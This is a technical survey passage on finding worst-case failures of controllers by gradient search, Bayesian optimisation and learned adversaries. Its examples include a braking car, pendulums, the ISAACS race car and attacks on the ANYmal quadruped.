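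Moving the start back by 1 cm moves the whole run back by 1 cm, including the point where the car brakes. The derivative in $p_0$ is therefore −1 instead of 0. The derivative in $v_0$ is 3.25 instead of 2, because a faster car also travels farther in the 1.25 seconds before it brakes. The derivative in $k$ is 0 instead of −1, because raising $k$ from 18 m to 18.01 m doesn't change which check triggers the brakes.

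These derivatives are correct for this simulator, but each describes only a short stretch between jumps. As $p_0$ grows, the loss falls by 1 m per metre and then jumps up by 2.5 m when the car brakes one check later, so the rise and fall cancel over a full cycle. A finite difference with a step of 2.5 m gives the correct overall slope of 0, while one with a step of 1 cm gives −1. As a function of $k$, the loss is constant between jumps, so backpropagation would give a zero gradient and training would not change $k$.

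Contact between objects has the same effect. A ball that just clears a wall lands far beyond it, while one thrown slightly lower hits the wall and drops at its base. Longer runs make the problem worse because they allow more such events and require multiplying more Jacobians before and after each one.

Actuator limits cause flat regions. Once a motor is at full torque, a small change in the controller's output has no effect, so the gradient for $\theta$ at that step is zero. The gradient for $x_0$ is usually nonzero because $\partial f / \partial x$ remains in $A_t$, but $A_t$ no longer includes the controller's correction. For an unstable system such as an upright pendulum, the remaining term makes deviations grow. The gradient for $x_0$ can also vanish if the simulator clamps the state itself, as Deng's point-mass simulator does to keep positions inside the arena.

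If the action has several components, the gradient can also be lost in only some directions. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) studies safeguards that replace an unsafe action with a safe one before it reaches the system. If many unsafe actions map to the same safe one, the safeguard's Jacobian loses rank, so changing the action in some directions has no effect on the run and provides no learning signal. The paper addresses this with modified mappings and hand-designed backward passes.

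### Averaging over random perturbations

A gradient estimate can also average over a neighbourhood instead of describing a single point. Draw random shifts $z_i$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, run the simulation from each shifted initial state, and compute

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L(x_0 + z_i) - L(x_0)}{\sigma^2}\, z_i$$

This method estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over the shifts. It uses only values of the loss, so steep slopes can't make the estimate explode. If the loss is continuous, averaging the simulator's exact gradients at the shifted points gives the same answer in expectation, usually with less noise.

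Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that whether exact gradients or estimates from loss values are better depends on the system. For the gradient with respect to the initial position of a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, the variance of the exact gradients overtook that of the estimates as the run became longer. They also simulated one block pushing another, with a spring to represent the contact. Exact gradients did better with a spring constant of 10, and the estimates did better with 1,000.

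At a jump, averaging exact gradients over samples gives the wrong answer. In the quarter-second example, every sample's derivative with respect to $k$ is exactly 0, so their average and variance are both 0. The zero variance makes the wrong average look reliable.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp fixes this in theory but rarely in practice. For example, if a derivative is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1, but a batch of 100 samples contains only zeros about 90% of the time. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They propose mixing the two estimates and limiting the weight of the exact gradients wherever those gradients are too inconsistent with the loss values.

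Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated those experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*. They confirmed the bias in tasks with explicit jumps, such as a ball hitting a wall, but found that the mixing rule needed thresholds from 0.005 to $10^8$, depending on the task. Their own test for jumps worked with the same setting for every task. They had also expected stiff contact in the pushing task to cause bias, but it caused variance instead.

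They then trained controllers for a cart with a pole, a one-legged robot and Ant, after making the ground contact of the one-legged robot 50 times stiffer than in earlier work and that of Ant 10 times stiffer. Here they used no test for jumps. At each time step they weighted the exact gradient by

$$\alpha = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1}$$

where $V_1$ is the variance of the exact gradients and $V_0$ that of the estimates from loss values. This gave the best results on both legged robots. On the one-legged robot, loss values alone even beat exact gradients alone.

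So noise seems to be the main obstacle on these standard benchmarks, and a fairly simple weighting deals with it. Deng's experiments are weaker evidence about crashes because all four tasks have deterministic dynamics and smooth rewards, chosen to favour simulator gradients. Except for the double pendulum, these comparisons also concern actions or controller parameters rather than initial states.

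Averaging the loss over random shifts can also hide failures from a worst-case search. Suppose the loss is −5 everywhere except in a strip of initial states 1 cm wide, where it is +10. With Gaussian shifts that have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the averaged loss in the middle of the strip is only about −4.4. The averaged loss still rises towards the strip from outside, where the exact gradient is zero, so it can help the adversary find the strip. But the adversary should rank initial states by their own loss, not the average, and keep any shifted run that fails.

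### Gradients through a learned model

When part of the simulator has no useful derivative, a neural network can replace it. Waymax, a driving simulator, has differentiable vehicle dynamics, but its checks for collisions and for leaving the road return only true or false. In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025) therefore train a small classifier to predict these events and use the classifier's gradient to adjust the car's planned actions. Other projects have no hand-written simulator and instead predict the next state with a world model, a network trained on recorded data.

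A learned model adds some error $e(x_0)$ to the loss, so the adversary maximizes $L + e$ instead of $L$. Training keeps the error small on the recorded data, but doesn't necessarily keep its slope small. For example, an error of $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. The adversary makes this worse because it selects the points where $L + e$ is highest, which tend to be points where $e$ is high.

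The problem grows with the number of inputs. If the error has a slope of 0.01 in each coordinate, moving two coordinates by 0.01 each can change the error by 0.0002, but moving 42,336 pixel values by the same amount can change it by more than 4. This is a good reason to search over a few physical coordinates instead of images.

Psenka and colleagues found an extreme case of this in world models trained on visual control tasks. They took states far from a goal and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between the model's predicted next state and the goal. After a tiny change to the state, the model predicted that an action of zero would reach the goal in a single time step. They report that they could easily steer the model towards any output they wanted. An adversary searching for crashes could therefore get the model to predict one from nearly any initial state,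 including states from which the real system is safe.

Their planner avoids this by blocking gradients with respect to states and using only the better-behaved gradients with respect to actions. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, with a horizon of 40, the success rate rose from 46.6% to 59.0%. The blocked version also adds a goal term at every step, which may account for some of the improvement. These rates count successes inside the learned model, so they don't show how many plans would work in reality.

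An adversary that searches over initial states can't use this remedy because it needs the gradient with respect to the state. It can use the model's gradient to find possible failures, then check them in a trusted simulator, which takes one rollout each. This removes false alarms before the controller is trained on them, but it doesn't recover real failures where the model wrongly predicts a safe run.

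## Searching for the worst initial state

To reach a bad initial state, the adversary has to take many steps up the gradient without leaving the allowed set $X_0$. Projected gradient ascent does this as follows:

1. Pick a starting point in $X_0$, usually at random.
2. Run the simulation and compute the loss and its gradient in $x_0$.
3. Move the initial state along the gradient, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$.
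4. If the new state lies outside $X_0$, replace it with the nearest state inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from 2 until a stopping rule applies, then return the state with the highest loss seen.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{X_0}\!\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha \nabla L(x^{(i)})\right)$$

where $\Pi_{X_0}$ is the projection. If $X_0$ is a range for each coordinate, the projection clips each coordinate to its range. If $X_0$ is a ball, it pulls the state straight back towards the centre until it touches the surface.

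This is the search for the braking car with $k = 18$ and $\alpha = 1$, starting 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s:

| Step | Initial speed $v_0$ (m/s) | Gradient in $v_0$ | Safety margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 2.88 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | −4.5 |

The last step would have raised the speed to 17.28 m/s, but the projection limits it to 15 m/s. Another step would change nothing, so the search stops. The initial distance stays at 30 m because it has no effect on the margin. The loss rises with speed everywhere in $X_0$, so −4.5 m is the true worst case.

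With $\alpha = 0.1$ the same climb takes 21 steps, and with a very large $\alpha$ the search can step over a narrow peak. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, multiply the step size by a constant greater than 1 after every improvement, and otherwise divide it by the same constant and try again. Their search stops after a maximum number of iterations, when the margin or the search point barely changes, or at the first violation, which for the car would be at 14.4 m/s. One violation is enough to prove the controller unsafe, but a search for the worst case has to continue past it.

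### Local peaks and restarts

The car's loss has a single peak, but most losses have several. One example is the loss of the car that checks its distance only every quarter of a second. Starting from (30, 10) with $\alpha = 1$, the search raises the initial speed to 15 m/s in two steps, then moves the start 1 m closer to the wall with each step. The loss climbs to 7.75 m at a distance of 26 m and falls to 5 m at 25 m, because the car brakes one check earlier. It climbs again to 8 m at 22 m and falls to 5.25 m at 21 m. The search ends at 20 m, the edge of $X_0$, with a loss of 6.25 m.

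This is why the program should return the best state it visited rather than the last one. The true worst case is just under 8.25 m, and it occurs at five distances, the nearest slightly above 21.75 m. With an adaptive step size, the search would have shortened its step after the drop at 25 m and approached the peak just above 25.5 m.

Here all five peaks are equally high. When they aren't, a climb usually ends at whichever peak is uphill from its starting point, which may not be the highest. The standard remedy is to restart from many random points and keep the highest result. This works better when the highest peak has a large basin, which is the set of starting points from which a climb reaches it.

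Suppose a failing region fills one part in 100,000 of $X_0$ but has a basin that fills 1%. About 300 restarts then have a 95% chance of finding it. If each climb takes 50 rollouts, that is 15,000 rollouts, compared with 300,000 for random testing. But if the loss is flat around the failing region, the basin is no larger than the region itself. The search then needs 300,000 restarts, or 15 million rollouts, which is 50 times as many as random testing needs.

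### Jumping to the boundary

Havens and colleagues mostly used a different update. Their allowed set is an ellipsoid around the system's rest state, which they place at zero:

$$\|C x_0\| \le r$$

The matrix $C$ sets the ellipsoid's shape and $r$ its size. They replace the loss with its linear approximation at the current point and maximise that over the surface of the ellipsoid, which has an exact solution:

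$$x^{(i+1)} = \frac{r}{\|C^{-\top} \nabla L\|}\,(C^\top C)^{-1} \nabla L$$

For a sphere, $C$ is the identity, and the formula jumps to the point on the surface in the direction of the gradient. It needs no step size, and the length of the gradient doesn't matter, which helps in long runs, where a good controller makes the gradient very small. In a test on a pendulum, the number of iterations needed by the standard update rose rapidly as the run grew from 10 to 150 time steps. The jump needed about the same number for runs of 10 to 1,000 steps.

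When the initial states form a box, the corresponding jump moves each coordinate to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its gradient. The braking car's initial speed would go from 10 to 15 m/s in a single search step.

The jump never tests the interior of the set. For example, if a car drives straight ahead past a pole from an initial sideways offset between −3 and 3 m, it hits the pole only when it starts near the middle, but every jump lands at −3 or 3 m. Havens and colleagues justify searching only the surface on the grounds that they are looking for the largest ellipsoid from which the system is stable. If the stable region has no holes, the first failures appear on the surface as the ellipsoid grows. For a general safety property, the safe region can have holes, as it does in the car example.

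### Estimating a region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of all initial states from which a system eventually settles to rest. Havens and colleagues can't simulate forever, so they accept an ellipsoid if

$$\max_{\|C x_0\| \le r} \|x_T\|^2 \le \delta$$

for a large number of steps $T$ and a small tolerance $\delta$. They find the largest acceptable radius by bisection. If the search finds a state that ends too far from rest, they try a smaller radius, and otherwise they try a larger one. Every failure the search misses therefore makes the estimated region too big.

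Havens and colleagues first tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a small neural-network controller, for which Yin, Seiler and Arcak had published a method that finds a provably stable region. The provable method replaces the network's nonlinear parts with looser bounds and solves a set of matrix inequalities, so its region is certain to be stable but smaller than necessary. The regions from gradient search contained the proven one and had several times its volume. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, Havens and colleagues could plot the true region, and their estimates were fairly close to it. The provable method doesn't scale well to networks with more than a thousand parameters, and they couldn't apply it to a controller that worked from camera images. Gradient search gave a very similar region for that controller.

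The next test was a pole balanced on a moving cart. With $T = 200$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimated stable radius was 0.181 for a controller that observed the state and 0.283 for one that observed images. For two linked poles, the radii fell to 0.034 and 0.077. The image controllers may have been more stable, but a less thorough search would also have produced larger radii.

Plots of the single-pole results show that both estimated regions contained initial states from which the pole falls. Havens and colleagues leave open whether the search got stuck at a local peak or the finite-time test passed states that fail only later. One rollout from such a state would show which happened, because if the state fails the test at $T = 200$, the search missed it.

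They then tried a system with a cubic equation of motion and a known region of attraction, in up to 1,000 dimensions:

$$\dot{x} = -(1 - x^\top M x)\,x$$

The system's region of attraction is the ellipsoid $x^\top M x < 1$, so the largest stable sphere has radius $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. Earlier methods based on polynomial proofs had difficulty above 10 dimensions. Gradient search handled a single 1,000-dimensional example in under four hours on a laptop, even though each finite-difference gradient required 1,001 rollouts. For dimensions up to 500, the results are averages over ten random examples per dimension. In these tests, the estimated radius was consistently close to the true one but usually slightly too large.

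They attribute this to the choice of $\delta$, which seems unlikely. In the equation's exact solution, a state 1% outside the region in its narrowest direction diverges to infinity after about 2 seconds. The test ran for 10 seconds, so it should have caught nearly every such state that the search tried. An incomplete search or an error in the numerical integration is a more likely cause.

The cubic system is also much easier than its dimension suggests. On any sphere inside the true region, the final distance from rest depends only on $x_0^\top M x_0$, which has two local maxima, at opposite ends of the ellipsoid's shortest axis. The jump update then reduces to a version of power iteration, a standard method for finding the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and it works from almost any starting point. The experiment is good evidence that the computation scales, but little evidence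 of how well the search works on controllers whose failures are scattered over many local maxima.

### Combining gradients with random search

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested whether gradients help when a random search chooses where to start. Their method can search over initial states and input signals, but their two case studies kept the initial state fixed and varied an input signal during the run. The harder case was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory. The adversary could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds.

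Gradient search alone failed from all three starting signals they tried. It reduced the margin from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004 each time, but never below zero. Their objective may be partly responsible. Since the STL margin isn't smooth, they find the critical time $t_*$ that determines it and the nearest point $z_*$ where the requirement would fail, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\|x(t_*) - z_*\|^2$$

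The gradient of this square shrinks to zero as the run approaches $z_*$, so it gives the search little push to cross the boundary and none to go far beyond it. In the other case study, the search did find a violation, but its margin was only $-7.7 \times 10^{-7}$. An adversary that needs severe failures for training would do better to follow the gradient of the margin itself.

They then compared four searches on the condenser, running each 50 times with a limit of 60 seconds per run. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local peak, but does so less often as the search goes on. The combined searches switched to gradients after 50 random samples or 30 annealing samples in a row without improvement.

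| Search | Runs that found a failure | Mean simulations | Mean time (s) | Mean lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 | 0.0843 |
| Annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 | 0.0503 |
| Random + gradients | 50 of 50 | 87 | 15.8 | −0.0018 |
| Annealing + gradients | 50 of 50 | 62 | 13.1 | −0.0016 |

This is a striking result for such a small change. At least 50 of the 87 simulations in the random version came before the first gradient step, so the gradient steps needed fewer than 40 to reach the failing region. The simulation count somewhat overstates the advantage, because each simulation took about twice as long when the program also computed gradients. The gradient-based search was still around four times faster than the searches that never succeeded. However, the result covers only one system, with one requirement and a failing region that random search could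 approach but not reach.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses no gradients and tries to learn as much as possible from every rollout. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss at each untested initial state and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then scores the untested states, and the program simulates the one with the highest score and updates the model. A common choice is expected improvement:

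$$\mathrm{EI}(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; L(x_0) - L_{\text{best}})\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{best}}$ is the highest loss so far, and the average is over the model's uncertainty. Suppose $L_{\text{best}}$ is 0. A state with a predicted loss of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008, while one with a predicted loss of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 has 0.40. The search therefore tries the second state, which has a lower predicted loss but might be much worse. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) instead uses entropy search, which picks the state whose result should most reduce uncertainty about where the global worst case lies.

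Xiong and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random sampling on 20 trained controllers. They slightly perturbed states from a safe run and used each perturbed state as a new initial state for the controller. Around each state from the run, Bayesian optimisation simulated 10 random perturbations and then 30 chosen by expected improvement. Random sampling used 40,000 perturbations for each controller.

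Bayesian optimisation produced a higher share of unsafe runs for all 20 controllers. For the pendulum the share rose from 0.03% to 8.72%, and for an F-16 flight controller from 0.01% to 2.60%. For one controller of a one-legged robot it rose only from 1.71% to 1.97%. These percentages can overstate how well the search works, because once it finds a failure it tends to draw more samples nearby. They don't measure how many different failures it finds or how severe they are. The comparison didn't include a gradient search.

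The search's main weakness is high-dimensional states. For a simulated humanoid with 44 observed values, Xiong and colleagues first ran the attack on all 44, then trained a classifier on the results to find the 9 that mattered most. Searching over only those 9 made 2.00% of runs unsafe, compared with 0.38% for random perturbations, but it can miss failures that depend on the other 35.

### Learning how the start affects the end

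In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala train a neural network that takes the state a run reaches at time $t$ and a small desired shift of that state, and predicts the change to the initial state that would produce the shift. They call this the inverse sensitivity.

To find a failure, the program picks a target state in the unsafe set and the time at which an existing run comes closest to it. It moves the run towards the target in small steps, uses the network to update the initial state, and projects the result onto $X_0$. Every $p$ steps, it reruns the simulation to correct accumulated errors. If each step covers a fraction $s$ of the remaining distance, an exact network would multiply the distance by $1 - sp$ per simulation. Goyal and colleagues prove a similar rate for a network with small errors, but warn that the method can fail badly on chaotic systems.

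NExG was compared with S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool that searches by random sampling, on 20 systems with neural-network controllers, with results averaged over 250 runs. On the four systems with two state variables, S-TaLiRo needed 8 to 24 simulations and NExG needed 3 or 4, and the failures they found were about equally severe. On the four systems with six variables, S-TaLiRo used almost its entire budget of 150 simulations, and its mean margin stayed positive. NExG needed 9 to 34 simulations on those systems, and its mean margin was negative on three of them. It was positive on the fourth and on two smaller systems.

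Those counts leave out the training data. For each system, NExG first simulated 40 random runs and 10 close neighbours of each, a total of 440, and then trained the network for 8 to 14 minutes. In two dimensions, S-TaLiRo would have found a failure long before NExG finished this preparation. The preparation can be worthwhile for a finished controller with many requirements to test, since the same network works for all of them. It is much less worthwhile during controller training, because every update changes the closed loop and makes the network outdated.

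Another approach is to learn the system's dynamics. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a neural network to the system's rate of change, converts the network into explicit formulas, and solves an optimal control problem on those formulas to find a counterexample. It updates the model with data from each new run of the real system.

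### When black-box search does better

In one or two dimensions, a plain grid is often the best choice. With 100 values per coordinate, a two-dimensional grid takes 10,000 rollouts and leaves no large gap untested. A six-dimensional grid would take a trillion, so a search guided by the loss becomes almost unavoidable. *Part-X* (2021) describes the same trade-off between random sampling, which makes coverage guarantees easy to derive, and local search, which needs fewer samples. It also reports good results from combining Bayesian optimisation with a local search.

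Black-box methods also have an advantage when the loss has jumps, because a gradient only describes how the loss changes between them. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, points out that some simulators deliberately return the derivative of a smoother model than the one they ran. That derivative can help a search, but the adversary should judge every step by the loss from the forward simulation.

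One alternative is particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate states towards the states with the highest losses found so far. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses it alongside projected gradient ascent because it needs no derivatives and so avoids vanishing and exploding gradients.

Gradient restarts are also inefficient when there are many separate failures with basins of very different sizes. Suppose one peak's basin fills 90% of $X_0$ and a worse peak's fills 0.1%. Out of 1,000 restarts, about 900 climb the same hill, and there is a 37% chance that none reaches the worse peak. Bayesian optimisation wastes fewer rollouts on a hill it has already explored, at least in low dimensions. (Langevin sampling, which adds noise to the gradient steps, aims to collect many different failures.)

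General knowledge about a system sometimes works better than both kinds of search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* lets a language model propose test inputs after reading the names of the system's inputs and outputs and the results of earlier runs. For example, knowing that an input is called "throttle" helps in finding a way to break a speed limit. On benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, this method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements. For six of them, it usually found a failure in its first simulation.

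### Reporting a search

Readers can't easily interpret a reported worst case unless they know how extensive the search was. The reported search budget should therefore include every rollout, including those used for finite-difference gradients, failed restarts and the training data of any learned model. If the search uses simulator gradients, the report should also give wall-clock time, because a gradient takes longer to compute than a plain rollout. Shu and colleagues also want papers on differentiable simulators to state exactly which derivative the simulator returns.

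Random searches need to be repeated several times and compared with a simple baseline. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) ran each randomised method 10 times and included pure random sampling to show how hard the benchmarks were. It also reported that the methods searched different spaces. One method could use any value for an input and another only four, so only one of them could find some of the failures.

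The final losses from all the restarts are much more informative than the maximum alone. If 100 random restarts end at only a few peaks, with many restarts at each, another large basin is unlikely. All 100 would miss a basin that fills 3% of $X_0$ only about 5% of the time. If 20 of the restarts each end at a peak that no other restart reached, the search is far from complete. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of such restarts, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next restart finds a new peak.

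Another good check is to run a different kind of search. If gradient ascent finds a worst loss of 3 m and Bayesian optimisation finds one of 5 m, gradient ascent fell short by at least 2 m. If both find 5 m, the result is more credible, and the more the methods differ, the more credible it is. Two gradient searches with different step sizes will probably both miss a thin failing region surrounded by flat loss, but a gradient search and a dense random sample are less likely to miss the same region.

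## Disturbances during the run and learned adversaries

Most of the searches so far chose an initial state and then let the run take its course. But a gust of wind can come at any moment, so an adversary may also choose the disturbance $w_t$ at every step. With $n$ state coordinates, $d$ disturbance coordinates and $T$ steps, the number of unknowns grows from $n$ to

$$n + dT$$

A pole balanced on a moving cart has four state coordinates. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let an adversary push the pole with a two-dimensional force at every step. Searching over both the initial state and the forces in a 200-step run therefore involves 4 + 2 × 200 = 404 unknowns.

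Gradient ascent scales well with this growth. One backward pass gives all 404 derivatives, because it already computes a costate for every step, and the projection clips each push to its limit. Finite differences would need 405 rollouts for a single gradient. Random sampling scales even worse, because pushes do the most damage when they are coordinated. If a fall takes 20 pushes in a specific left-right pattern, 20 random pushes have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it.

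### What the adversary knows

An adversary can be a disturbance sequence fixed before the run starts, or a policy that chooses each push from the current state. For a fixed controller, a known initial state and no randomness, the worst-case loss is the same for both, even though the policy can react. This is because we can run the policy once, record its pushes and replay them as a fixed sequence to get the same run.

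The policy has an advantage over the sequence when the run can vary. From a different initial state, the recorded pushes may come at the wrong moments, while the policy adjusts to the new run. The same is true if the sensors are noisy or the controller picks its actions partly at random.

The order of moves also matters. In a toy game, a controller moves a cart 1 m left or right, and a gust moves it another 1 m left or right. The cart falls off its platform if it ends 2 m from the centre.

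- If the controller knows the gust in advance, it moves the other way and the cart never falls.
- If the adversary picks the gust after seeing the move, the cart always falls.
- If neither knows the other's choice and the controller tosses a coin, the cart falls half the time.

In worst-case training, the adversary searches for disturbances after the controller's parameters are fixed. This is a cautious assumption, because real wind doesn't depend on the controller's next action. A controller that is safe against this fully informed adversary is also safe against any disturbance within the same limits that depends on less information.

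### How strong the adversary may be

Suppose a disturbance can weaken the brakes of the car that starts 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s and starts braking $k = 18$ m from it. If the brakes give 3 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 16.7 m to stop and still stops in time. At 2 m/s² it needs 25 m and overshoots by 7 m, which training can fix by raising $k$ above 25 m. At 1.5 m/s² it needs 33.3 m, so it hits the wall however early it brakes. If the adversary can switch the brakes off completely, $k$ has no effect on the run, so the gradient for $k$ is zero and training cannot use the crash to adjust $k$.

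In Pinto and colleagues' method, the designer sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. A maximum of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and a larger one makes the controller train on worse runs. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task.

One remedy is to start with a weak adversary. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, raise the limit from zero to its full value over the first 75% of training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also makes training gradually harder by adapting a regularisation term that restrains the adversary.

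### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues wanted controllers that would still work when moved from a simulator to the real world. They reasoned that an error in the simulator acts much like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force opposes the motion of the robot's feet. A controller that can withstand a wide range of forces should therefore also tolerate many modelling errors.

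The adversary is a second neural network. At each step, both networks receive the current state, the controller returns its action and the adversary returns its forces. The adversary's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Training then works as follows:

1. Give both networks random parameters.
2. Keep the adversary fixed, simulate runs, and update the controller to increase its reward.
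3. Keep the controller fixed, simulate new runs, and update the adversary to reduce the controller's reward.
4. Repeat from 2.

The adversary has to keep learning, or the controller could specialise in resisting one fixed pattern of pushes. The controller and the adversary both learn by standard reinforcement learning, so neither update needs a gradient from the simulator.

A learned adversary can choose pushes that exploit the current state. For example, when the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up further to stay under the pole, and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the controller could correct it by slowing down.

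Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task with an adversary and 50 without. On the four harder tasks, in which simulated robots swim, hop or run, the adversarially trained controllers had a higher mean reward even when nothing disturbed them. The best controllers from each group were closer in reward. The best adversarially trained controller was 7% and 8% ahead on two tasks and about 1% behind on the other two.

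The adversarial controllers also did better against new adversaries, but this test favours them because the new adversaries resembled the ones from training. Tests with altered mass and friction are more convincing because training did not vary either one, and the adversarial controllers generally did better in those tests too. But all of these scores are average rewards from random initial states, so they are weak evidence about the worst-case loss.

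### ISAACS and the safety game

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, replace the task reward with a safety margin. Let $g(x)$ be the margin of a single state, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle, and let $\pi^u$ and $\pi^d$ be the controller and the disturbance policy. The value of an initial state is

$$V(x_0) = \max_{\pi^u} \min_{\pi^d} \min_t\, g(x_t)$$

This is the safety margin that the best controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. For the car at 30 m and 10 m/s, with a disturbance that can weaken the brakes to 2 m/s², the best controller brakes at once and stops after 25 m. The value is therefore 5 m, although the controller with $k = 18$ m would hit the wall.

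The value also obeys a rule that links each state to the next, the Isaacs equation:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u \min_w V(f(x, u, w))\Big\}$$

The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state. The disturbance $w$ comes after the action $u$, as in the toy game where the cart always falls. A program can solve this equation on a grid, but only for up to about six state variables.

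ISAACS finds an approximate solution by training three networks, a controller, a disturbance policy and a critic, which predicts the value that follows from a given state, action and disturbance:

1. Train a controller without disturbances, then train a disturbance policy against it. These are the starting points.
2. Simulate runs and store every step together with its margin.
3. Update the critic so that its predictions agree with a slightly discounted version of the Isaacs equation.
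4. Update the disturbance policy to lower the predicted value and the controller to raise it. The controller gets fewer updates, so the disturbance policy has time to adapt to it.
5. Periodically add the current controller and disturbance policy to a leaderboard, simulate every pairing, and drop the policies that win least often.

Each training run draws its disturbance policy from the leaderboard, favoring those that caused the most failures. The controller therefore keeps training against strong past policies as well as recent ones.

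Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car that had to avoid obstacles and stay on a straight road. The car's state had five variables (two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle), and the disturbance could alter the rate of change of all five. They chose this system because they could still solve it on a grid, using about 91 million cells. The solution gave them a nearly exact worst-case disturbance to test against, which is rarely available.

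Controllers trained with no disturbance or with random ones got worse quickly against that disturbance as the permitted disturbance grew. The ISAACS controller trained with the largest limit came close to the optimal one. Hsu and colleagues also examined initial states that shared the same speed, heading and steering angle. The ISAACS controller failed from 10.4% of those from which the optimal controller stays safe.

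The learned disturbance was weaker than the true worst case. Of the states from which the ISAACS controller fails against the exact disturbance, 12% looked safe against the learned one. This directly measures the gap between the found and the true worst case, which was possible because the system has only five state variables and would not have been possible for a larger robot.

The gap also affects safety filters, which override an ordinary controller when its next action would be dangerous. Hsu and colleagues tested several filters from 395 initial states that the ISAACS controller could handle. A filter that relied on the critic's prediction kept 94% of runs safe, and one that simulated the learned disturbance kept 99% safe. A third filter checked a region containing every state that any permitted disturbance could cause, and it kept all runs safe when it looked far enough ahead. It intervened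 more often than the filter that simulated the learned disturbance.

### Attacks on four-legged robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a much more mature walking controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. A team had used the controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in caves and tunnels, and it rarely failed in the real world.

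The adversary could do three things:

- change the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, and the turning command by up to 0.5 radians per second
- add an error of up to 3° to each angle of the robot's estimated orientation
- push on the feet with forces of up to 15 N, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg

Only the forces act on the robot's body. The other two change the controller's input, so they do harm only through the actions the controller takes. The 3° limit was realistic because the robot's own estimate was off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

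Adversaries often jump between extremes, because if the loss is roughly linear in a disturbance, the worst disturbance is at one of its two limits. Real sensor errors change more smoothly, so Shi and colleagues let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds and added a penalty that makes the adversary's output vary smoothly with the state.

Within these limits, commands, orientation errors or forces alone could not make the robot fall, but any two of them together could. This is a good argument against testing only one disturbance at a time. On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. On flat ground, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° but stayed up with errors of up to 2°, both in simulation and in reality.

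They also compared the learned adversary with standard push tests and human operators, using a simpler walking controller. In 1,000 trials, none of four standard push tests made the robot fall, while a learned adversary with the same 100 N limit made it fall every time. They then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it with joysticks. Three succeeded, and the fastest took 4.0 seconds on average. An adversary restricted to similar information and reaction speed took 1.38 seconds.

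The adversary's success depended heavily on its reward. When Shi and colleagues reversed the sign of the controller's reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done, the adversary made the robot walk badly but not fall. The adversary gained from the controller's penalties for walking badly, and a fall would have ended them. The reward that Shi and colleagues designed instead penalizes the adversary for every step on which the robot hasn't failed, and adds small bonuses for tilting, shaking and overloaded joints. Without the bonus for overloaded joints, training took 720 iterations instead of 240.

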